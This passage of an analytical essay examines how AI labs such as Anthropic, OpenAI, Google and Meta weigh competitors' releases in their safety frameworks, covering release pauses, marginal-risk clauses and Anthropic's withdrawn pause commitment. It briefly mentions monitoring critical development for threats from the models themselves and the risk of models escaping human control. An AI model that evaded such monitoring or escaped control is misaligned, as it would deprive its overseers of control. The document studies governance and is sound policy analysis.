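Amodei answered at length. He called the four commercial items ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown, and he defended the two changes to the safety rules as necessary flexibility. He accepted that the company could have handled the last three better. Then he gave a list of his own, of choices from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic a great deal commercially:

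- support for SB 53 and for export controls on AI technology
- strict filters on biology, after trials suggested that models could help people make weapons
- the delay to Mythos
- a clash with the US Department of War
- a refusal to sell to companies based in China
- long published reports on its models' risks
- a contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

He thought these far outweighed Calvin's list, and said he had repeatedly learned from experience that the race to the top was "hugely more effective" when the company practising it was at the frontier.

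Mowshowitz accepts that the choices involved sacrifices and sees no hidden scheme behind them, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to choose as it did, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. That seems a fair judgment of Anthropic's sincerity. The list is much weaker evidence for the race to the top, because it records what Anthropic gave up but not whether anyone followed. OpenAI, its main rival, did the opposite on two of the items. It was selling GPT-5.5 to anyone and, as Mowshowitz notes, was ceasing to support export controls while Anthropic continued to support them.

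The remark about second place is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's footnote a month later, where he wrote that a company that isn't leading can still raise standards. The footnote is more careful, and it allows for a lab that stays slightly behind.

The draft bill shows that a lab with a strong voice in Washington can weaken the rules as well as strengthen them, and that the public may find out which it is doing only if somebody leaks the draft. Mowshowitz thought the bill overrode state laws so broadly that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

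### An argument that suits its author

Mowshowitz mainly objects that Anthropic is running two races at once. It races towards superintelligence to lead, and it races to the top on safety, and rivals feel pressure to join both. People who think Anthropic's safety practices are close to good enough may accept that trade-off. Mowshowitz thinks the practices are "woefully inadequate" and that rivals who copied them perfectly would still be building something too dangerous, and doing so sooner. He also cites the concession that a lab can race to the top on safety while in second place on capabilities.

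The argument is also a poor guide to what to release. If more capable products bring more influence, and influence improves safety, then there is a reason to release every stronger product, and the argument provides no criterion for when to stop. Anthropic does stop sometimes, as it did with Mythos Preview, and Amodei says that it would stop altogether if it no longer believed that anyone could build AI safely. But those limits come from a judgment about how dangerous a model is, and the race to the top only adds a reason to be lenient in that judgment.

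The people who make this argument also benefit from it. In September, Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. Karpf believes that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, and notes that he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The listing went ahead on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest sum on record. Self-interest doesn't make an argument wrong, but it is a reason to give less weight to Amodei's recollections of what happens after recruits speak to rivals, and more to cases that outsiders can check, such as Altman's reply.

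Some of Anthropic's researchers no longer accept the argument. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in the preceding months, some because they thought it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over safety, spoke to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The researchers' departures weaken the theory because it relies on safety-minded people wanting to work at the leading lab.

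The critics' charge about speed has some support. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. This estimate measures Anthropic's own pace and doesn't show how much faster other labs moved as a result.

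Other critics did not want even a careful lab to lead. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In his September essay, Amodei argues that a pause made little sense then because researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones they had, whereas they can learn a lot from current ones, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He may be right about 2023, but the same reasoning would have supported building stronger models first at almost any point, and a lab that always expects to learn more from the next model will find it hard to recognise when to slow down.

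### The pauses announced on 30 November 2026

Amodei's November essay also announced that Anthropic was holding back, and reporters described the decision differently. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported for CNN that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. Nolan's headline also refers to a paused release, but the article describes a delay in training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists "pausing model launches" among Anthropic's voluntary steps and reports the training delay separately.

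As CNN words it, the release pause covers only the general release of new models. Customers keep the models they have, and Anthropic could still give a new model to selected partners or use it internally. Lotz doesn't name any models or give a date or test for resuming launches.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will use the time to make the model file harder to steal and to improve alignment, meaning how well the model follows human intentions and values. If it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer. It is also moving more than 100 people, including senior leaders, from building models to working on safety and security.

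Amodei said that no incident lay behind the delay. Rumours had spread that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had found cryptographic weaknesses and restricted access to the findings. Nobody has shown a connection between the findings and the delay. If there is none, the delay was the kind of pause that critics had asked for in September, made before something goes wrong.

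How much the six-week delay matters is open to dispute. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. Both could be right, because a delay can set a lab back against its competitors while barely affecting when dangerous AI arrives.

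Investors didn't seem worried, as Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day. One day's trading has many causes, but if investors do reward caution, the delay was less of a sacrifice than Amodei suggested. Rivals would also have more reason to copy the practice, which would help the race to the top.

None of the reported reasons or conditions concerns what competitors release. In 2022, Anthropic's wait ended when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. If OpenAI started selling a stronger model this December, the stated reasons for both the release pause and the training delay would be just as good.

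Anthropic acts less independently of its rivals on a third measure. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. Until then, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days on its own for each model that advances the frontier. Lifland's group estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, while the longer wait would delay it by about two months. Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever its competitors do. Amodei's view that Anthropic's influence comes from leading supports the opposite conclusion, because the leading labs are a few months apart and one that waited three months alone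 could lose the position from which it hoped to make the others wait too.

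## The case for allowing releases that add little to existing risk

Unlike those who want a safety-focused lab to lead or to follow, some people think the order of releases matters much less than the total risk to the world. They conclude that a lab may release anything that leaves that risk roughly unchanged. When a new release would add little risk, the usual reason is that a rival has already released something similar, though strong safeguards could have the same effect.

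A lab's new model might help amateurs break into badly protected websites when a free model that nobody can recall already does this equally well. If the lab holds its model back, it loses customers, and the websites are no safer from anyone who knows about the free model. If its engineers spend months building filters for this skill, they have less time to work on dangers that no other model poses yet. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, criticises this reasoning at length, but grants that it seems reasonable at first sight to ask why a company should pay for safeguards that don't make the world noticeably safer.

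Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that restraint can make things worse. It argues that if one developer pauses to improve its safety measures while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. The policy says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Other industries also compare new risks with existing ones. European transport regulators use a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing one. This rule can only raise standards, whereas an AI company that compares itself with a careless competitor may lower its own. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had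 killed more people. Their nearest precedent is virus research, where one more laboratory working on a virus that many already hold may add relatively little risk, though those laboratories work under much stricter oversight than AI developers do.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's safety framework, called the Preparedness Framework, requires safeguards for dangerous capabilities that the company rates High or Critical. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause covering the case in which another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then relax its own requirements for that capability, on four conditions:

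- It has rigorously confirmed that the risks really have changed.
- It tells the public that it is making an adjustment.
- It judges that the adjustment won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.
- It keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The clause is about safeguards, and a lab can match a rival's capability while keeping its own safeguards just as strong. But if a company must finish its safeguards before selling a dangerous model, it can sell the model sooner by lowering its requirements for them.

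If OpenAI cared only about total risk, the judgment about overall harm would be enough. It added the promise to stay stronger than the rival to avoid a race to the bottom, and the promise would partly work. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 90% of attempts to misuse some skill and a rival's block 40%. OpenAI could drop to 41% if it judged that the overall risk would barely change. If every developer made the same promise, none could use the clause to go below the laxest of them, and at worst their safeguards would all end up just above 40%.

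The safeguards would go lower only if a developer that had made no such promise weakened its own. Open weights bring the lower limit close to zero, because users can remove the model's refusals and almost any filter is stronger than none. OpenAI would then depend almost entirely on its own judgment of what a "meaningful" increase in risk is. Williams and colleagues point out that the companies' frameworks don't explain how to make such judgments.

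Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. It is unclear whether the clause is still in force. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI says it will keep using and changing the Preparedness Framework, so it could drop or rewrite any part. As written, the clause requires OpenAI to publicly disclose any use of it. Williams and colleagues, writing six months after OpenAI adopted the clause, describe no such case.

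OpenAI could not have used the clause to justify its general release of GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, because the clause applies only when a rival has been less careful, and Anthropic had guarded Mythos Preview more tightly.

### Anthropic's rules for arguing from marginal risk

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in July 2026 and was still current in early December. Until February 2026, the company promised to keep the absolute risk of its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. But an executive quoted by Semafor said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

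The policy now defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that Anthropic's systems pose relatively less risk given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. Anthropic may use this argument, but it must do so openly. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report must estimate the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk that competitors' models already pose.

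Further duties apply if Anthropic decides that systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry and relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead. The report must then disclose four more things:

- how Anthropic's models and safeguards, present and future, compare with its competitors'
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models or advancing the frontier
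- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic also requires explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board.

This procedure is heavier than OpenAI's but puts fewer limits on the decision. Anthropic does not have to show that the total risk would stay about the same, or that its safeguards would stay stronger than a rival's. It does plan to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons regardless of what others do. The extra disclosures also depend on Anthropic's own finding that the industry-wide risk is high, so a company that wanted to avoid them could rate the risk as moderate.

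#### The three scenarios in Appendix A

An appendix to Anthropic's policy describes three situations in which competitors' behaviour changes what the company promises to do. In the appendix, "highly capable" means that a model crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment until it has one or loses its significant lead |
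| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, delaying until it can |
| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

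The table leaves out the situation that matters most here, in which Anthropic and a rival with poor safeguards both have highly capable models. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies in that case, because it isn't clearly in the lead and its competitors don't all have strong safety measures. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. That may well be sincere, but it leaves the decision to the company when pausing would put it at a disadvantage to a competitor.

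The standards of evidence also favor release. Anthropic promises to delay only if it has clear evidence that its rivals are behind or strong evidence that they are safe, and it concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to know which scenario applies. A more cautious policy would require a delay unless Anthropic had clear evidence that a rival was close.

The promises to delay also don't cover a model that is dangerous only because it is good at hacking. The policy's four capability thresholds cover two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not hacking. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August report, Mowshowitz finds it odd to leave hacking out of the main threats. Nothing in the appendix would have made Anthropic restrict Mythos Preview in April, or stopped it from selling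 the model to everyone once GPT-5.5 was out. Someone who looked only at marginal risk would still have had a reason to hold it back in May, because it was better at exploiting flaws than any model customers could already buy.

### Google, Meta and the last link in the chain

By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to their competitors, according to Williams and colleagues. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept a narrower one, under which Google may protect a model less strictly against theft if the model can do nothing meaningfully different from public models with weaker security.

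The case for comparing a model with those already available is probably strongest for security against theft. A thief has little reason to steal a model when an equally good one is free to download, so extra security would mainly protect Google's trade secrets. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also appears to let companies compare their models with open ones when deciding on security, though Williams and colleagues think it is less clear whether they may do so for other safeguards.

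Meta went furthest in its February 2025 framework, under which a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose Meta and a competitor both sell models that could help a terrorist start a pandemic. If the terrorist could use either one, the pandemic doesn't depend on Meta's model or on the competitor's, so neither model meets the threshold, even though the danger comes entirely from the two of them. Meta did not explain clearly how it would apply the test, so the test may have been stricter in practice.

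Courts have dealt with similar arguments. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who is employed at five asbestos mines over a career, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company could say that its own carelessness made no difference, because the other four would have caused the disease anyway. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold every company liable. A lab may therefore be partly responsible for the outcome even if it is right that its release changes nothing.

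### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers its models and conduct up to 15 July. Mowshowitz approves that it considers both absolute risk and marginal risk, which is the risk Anthropic's models add given that everyone else's exist. Anthropic concluded that continuing to develop AI passes a cost-benefit test.

Anthropic could reach that conclusion without relying heavily on comparisons with its competitors, because it rated the absolute risks of its own models as low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" after a series of security incidents. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's rating as low for automated research, with less confidence than before, and low but not negligible for biological weapons.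 These ratings concern Anthropic's own systems, whereas the special procedure depends on risk across the industry, but they make it unlikely that the August report seriously tested the procedure.

Some of the report resembles what the procedure would require anyway. Anthropic lists the benefits of its position at the frontier, including its handling of Mythos Preview, its support for safety laws and the information it publishes. It also acknowledges that its work speeds up other developers. A comparison with rivals' current models would miss this effect, which appears in their later models. Mowshowitz sees merit in several of the claimed benefits but thinks Anthropic can't be objective about whether they outweigh the risks.

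The report also disclosed a system called Model 2, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which Anthropic planned to use only internally. Marginal risk is of little help in assessing such a model. Its main risks come from what it does inside the company, including work on its successors, and the proper comparison would be with competitors' internal models, which Anthropic can't examine.

### The November finding on automated research

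The "in the lead" scenario could now apply. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in a 10 November amendment to its stock-market prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

Anthropic can meet that threshold in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is to observe or expect AI progress at double both the rate it would expect if AI weren't contributing significantly to the research and the fastest rate it has seen without such a contribution over at least three generations of models. In the second case, automation must also be plausibly responsible for much of the increase, and further acceleration must be likely.

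Doubling the rate is a bigger change than it sounds. Suppose that in a normal year a company triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms, so its effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, it would fit two such years into one, and its effective scale would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times.

Anthropic based its finding about the pace of progress on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report on the model's abilities and risks, is dated the day before the filing. It states that Anthropic does not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model does not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. As Zinner points out, the finding is compatible with the system card because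 the finding is about where the company expects its research to go, while the card's assessment is about a single model.

A good reason to count expectations is that by the time tests show models improving faster, the research that caused the improvement is finished. On 2 November, Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. But others will find it hard to assess a finding based on forecasts, and the filing doesn't state which models Anthropic has in mind or when it expects them.

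In August, Anthropic put the acceleration of AI research at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not yet crossed the threshold. Nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, yet under the policy the difference could determine whether Anthropic must delay.

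#### Whether Anthropic is "in the lead"

The scenario applies only if Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to build one. By Anthropic's own assessment, Mythos 5.2 does not qualify. The models behind the November finding might qualify, and if they are close to completion, this part of the test is met. The policy is awkward here because the threshold can concern a trend across several models, while the scenario refers to a single model. Anthropic says it intends the two to match, so arguing that the company had crossed the threshold without any model having done so would be a weak excuse.

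The scenario also requires Anthropic to have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It probably doesn't, since the leading labs are close in capability and Anthropic can't see most of what its competitors do internally. So the scenario probably doesn't apply, and the November finding probably doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay anything. In the filing, the company said only that it was still evaluating the implications.

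This result is uncomfortable for a company that defends its strategy by citing the influence it gains at the frontier. Anthropic can be far enough ahead to shape the industry without owing it a delay, because a company can have the best product without clear evidence of a significant lead in automated research. But Anthropic judges for itself how large its lead is, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

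Once Anthropic reaches the threshold, its policy calls for it to log all critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for threats from insiders or the models themselves, and pursue ambitious security research. It expects to do this whatever its competitors do. The pauses it announced on 30 November also resemble what the "in the lead" scenario requires, because Anthropic meant to use the time to improve security and alignment. But they could equally be voluntary caution, which the policy permits in any situation. If so, Anthropic acted more cautiously than its rules about competitors required, which is encouraging about its current leaders but doesn't make the rules stronger.

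### Ten small steps

Most critics of the marginal-risk argument would accept that an exact copy of a harmless product does no harm. They worry mainly about what happens when many companies use the argument one after another.

Suppose the most dangerous model available scores 20 on some scale of risk, and a lab may release any model that scores up to 5 points higher than the most dangerous one available. The first lab releases a model that scores 25, so the next lab may release one that scores 30. After ten such releases the score is 70 and no lab has broken the rule, even though every lab would have refused to go from 20 to 70 in one step.

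Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice the water slowly heating up. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep". Bengio and colleagues raised the same concern about successive releases.

A defender could tighten the rule so that a lab may match the best available model but never exceed it. The score would then stay at 20 if labs could measure their rivals precisely, but they can't. Even if labs overestimated and underestimated their rivals equally often, the mistakes might still raise the maximum, because the most dangerous release sets the new comparison. The errors probably also lean toward riskier releases, since a company that wants to launch has an incentive to overestimate what its competitor's model can do and underestimate how well the competitor has guarded it. An honest outsider could make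 the same mistakes, because companies tend to publicise their models' abilities and keep quiet about some of their safeguards.

Models can also overtake each other on different skills. For example, one lab's model might match its rival's at finding software flaws and be slightly better at exploiting them. The rival's next model might then catch up on exploitation and pull ahead on another skill. Each lab can describe its release as a match overall, even though the best performance available on every skill keeps improving.

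Risk could also rise suddenly. If one developer drops its safeguards and five others have rules that let them respond, all five may weaken theirs within weeks. Williams and colleagues describe this as letting the least responsible developer set the standard for the whole industry. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the developer it is responding to would limit the weakening, and the need for approval from Anthropic's board and trust might too, but neither would prevent it.

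#### "It would have happened anyway"

Defenders can fairly reply that the rule did not cause the rise. Some developers would keep releasing stronger models whatever a safety-focused lab did, so the score in the example would have reached 70 anyway. The lab should answer for the difference it makes, and if it can show that this is close to zero, critics should direct their complaints at whoever released first.

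The strength of this reply depends on who the other developers are. It is strong if they are companies that no argument could slow down. But several of the leading developers have written similar reasoning into their own frameworks. If Anthropic and OpenAI each proceed because the other will, each is right about the other, but together they cause an outcome that both describe as inevitable. A lab therefore can't fully excuse its release by citing rivals who reason the same way.

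Anthropic's policy is partly an attempt to deal with this. By promising to match competitors that have strong safety measures, Anthropic assures OpenAI and Google that it would not undercut them if they could all show that their models were safe. The promise is useful, and more than most companies have offered. It would be more useful if it did not require strong evidence about every competitor to take effect, since a single secretive or careless one releases Anthropic from it.

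### Better defences and fixed baselines

The arithmetic of the ten steps assumes that a given skill stays equally dangerous. It may not. Software companies fix flaws, banks improve their fraud checks, and governments learn what to look for, so a model that would have been alarming in 2024 may be fairly harmless by 2027. If each release adds *d* points of risk and better defences remove *r* points before the next one, then after *n* releases:

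total increase in risk = *n* × (*d* − *r*)

If *d* and *r* are both 5, ten releases add nothing. If *r* is 3, they add 20 points, still much less than 50.

The reply is strongest for hacking, because the same models that find flaws for attackers can find them for defenders. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview was based on this idea. The reply is weaker for biological weapons, because protection against a new virus can't be downloaded like a software patch. It is weaker still for models that escape human control, because the defenders may be using the same models they are defending against. The reply also depends on how much time defenders have. An open-weight model caught up after about seven months, which is long enough for a large bank to fix its most important systems, but probably not for every hospital and town council. A lab that relies on this reply should say what value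 of *r* it expects, and for which kind of harm.

A more direct remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. If every lab compares its model with what people could do in 2023, the tenth release in the example counts as a rise of 50 points, however little it adds to the ninth. Companies already do something like this for some risks. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model could replace experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of the baseline for that comparison. OpenAI's 2021 baseline for help to novice weapon-makers worked the same way.

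At both companies, the fixed date helps determine whether a model is dangerous, but competitors can still affect what the company does about it. OpenAI could find that a model gives novices far more help than they had in 2021, rate it High, and then relax the safeguards under the adjustment clause because a rival was already selling something similar without comparable ones. A fixed baseline therefore keeps the risk measurement from shifting as rivals release models, but small increases in risk can still add up unless the baseline also limits the company's decision.

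One option is to cap total risk. Suppose developers agreed that it could rise by no more than 20 points above its 2023 level. Four releases that each added 5 points would use up the allowance, and a fifth would have to wait for better safeguards or defences. Labs could still use marginal risk to decide which small increases were worth accepting, as long as the total stayed within the cap.

A cap would also bring back the problem that the marginal argument was meant to solve. Once a careful lab has used up its allowance, it can't match a rival's release, even though the rival's equally dangerous model stays on sale. Customers go to the rival and the world is hardly any safer. To be fair and effective, the cap would have to apply to the rival too, and no lab can impose that on its own. Anthropic says much the same about its recommendations for the industry. It thinks third parties should probably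 put them into effect by deciding which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

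## The case for judging each release by its own danger

Some people think a safety-focused lab should limit how dangerous its own products can be and keep to that limit whatever its competitors do, even though it can't impose the limit on them. On this view, the lab should release a model only if the harm it could do with its safeguards on would be acceptable even if no other company sold anything like it. They also think a reckless rival is responsible for its own model, and that its decision to release it doesn't justify other labs in copying it.

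Under this rule, it doesn't matter whether competitors have already released a capability. A lab could launch a better translation tool before anyone else, because the tool would do little harm. The lab could not sell a model that coached amateurs in making nerve gas, even if five competitors already did. It would lose customers, and the amateurs would get help from one of the five. Anyone who defends the rule has to explain why the lab should refuse when refusing protects hardly anyone.

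### Anthropic's rule from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic once held this position. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs. It put Claude 2 at level 2. A model reached level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised not to deploy a level 3 model until outside experts had tried hard to get it to help cause a catastrophe and failed. It also promised to pause training if it couldn't protect such a model from theft.

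A footnote dealt with competitors. The levels measured risk "relative to baseline, excluding other advanced AI systems". That baseline could change, so Anthropic might return a model from level 3 to level 2 if defences against biological or computer attacks improved, or if dangerous information became easier to find. But it would not count information that people could get from other companies' language models, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". Anthropic wrote that the fact that those models posed a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

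The policy needed that footnote because it elsewhere defined a catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly caused and that "wouldn't have occurred without it". Without the footnote, that wording would be close to the test Meta later adopted, under which two equally dangerous models can each pass because the other exists.

In 2023, Anthropic's only exception was for an extreme emergency. It could imagine loosening its restrictions if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help to stop it. Anthropic would first consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible. The exception would not have covered a competitor merely selling a model with weak filters.

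Anthropic kept the absolute standard in version 2, of October 2024, but made the exception much wider. It judged whether a model helped people make weapons by comparing what they could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023, assuming they had money, up to a year and no special expertise. But a footnote said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world, because Anthropic's models would then add only a small risk. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

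The exception was still in version 2.2, released in May 2025, the last version before the overhaul. Williams and Freund conclude in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, that the exception made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. From October 2024, Anthropic measured danger in absolute terms but could decide how to respond in marginal terms. OpenAI added its adjustment clause six months later.

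The rule also had a gap, because Anthropic set no threshold for hacking in version 2.2. It listed hacking only as a capability to investigate, for which it might consider tiered access or a phased release. A year later it did roughly that with Mythos Preview, though the rule didn't require it.

### Why Anthropic gave it up

Version 3 replaced the rule on 24 February 2026. The main reason Anthropic gave was the collective action problem, in which one careful developer cannot keep the world safe by stopping while the others carry on. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, made the same point to TIME magazine. Semafor noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently voiced a similar worry that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

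In its announcement, Anthropic admitted that part of its original plan had failed. It had hoped that it would be clear when a model crossed a threshold, and that it could use this to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead it found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but those results were ambiguous too, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Meanwhile the political mood had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards the policy would require for later models looked impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing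 a model was "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have defined the later safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily. It said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky (2026) gave the fullest defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. (He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and critics have pointed out his financial interest.) He thinks unilateral promises to pause were never a good idea, and that the old rule distorted the company's judgment. If staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have to protect it against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no way to do that within about two years without pausing, perhaps for years, or giving security so much priority that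 the effect would be much the same. Staff therefore had a strong reason to conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold.

He also describes what the rule achieved. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer show that its newest model was below the threshold for helping novices make weapons, so it applied the stricter protections as a precaution. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to misuse for weapons without this policy or a very similar one. He concludes that a commitment works best when the target is ambitious but achievable.

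That is a good argument against promising the impossible, but a weaker one against judging releases by their own danger, because most of what Karnofsky found unachievable concerned theft, and a trained model can be stolen whether or not the lab sells it. Filters against misuse proved achievable, and some other companies later built similar ones. A lab could give up the promise to pause training and still refuse to put a dangerous model on general sale, whatever its rivals were selling. Version 3 keeps a rule of this kind for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic could have extended it to other harms, though at the higher thresholds it might have needed filters that could withstand a state's experts, which would be much harder to build.

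### A promise, withdrawn

Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that some now thought no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever had the faintest faith in the policy, and asked people to remember that he had called it empty. (A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked where Yudkowsky had said so in advance.)

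Karnofsky answers that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. He is right that Anthropic could revise it, since the 2023 policy set out a procedure for changes, with board approval. But Anthropic didn't include the warning about other developers until October 2024. Before that, the policy mentioned rogue states and imminent catastrophe, and its only statement about ordinary competitors was that their models were no excuse.

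Anthropic also described the policy as binding. When the British government endorsed policies of this kind in 2023, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called its own policy protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting" and said the commitment to pause was perhaps the most notable part. One critic, who had pressed employees about the supposed promise not to push the frontier, recalls being told more than a dozen times that the RSP, by contrast, was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it.

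Anthropic withdrew its promise publicly, by the procedure it had published, before it had any reason to invoke the promise. Karnofsky says that the risk from the company's models was not yet high. Withdrawing the promise openly was better than leaving it in place and ignoring it, or quietly invoking the exception. But people had made plans that relied on it, and Anthropic had already dropped another commitment. In March 2025, before releasing Claude Opus 4, it abandoned a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised that change at the time. If a company can cancel a promise whenever it becomes hard to keep, outsiders can count on little more than being told about the change.

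Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to accept it. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and rely on the exception, or drop it and explain why. Relying on the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't, so they preferred the more honest option of dropping the promise and explaining why. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models that pose unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the retreat without adopting the reports that came with it. Mowshowitz was harsher, reading version 3 as leaving "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about which models to release, because Anthropic itself decides whether the argument it promises to make is good.

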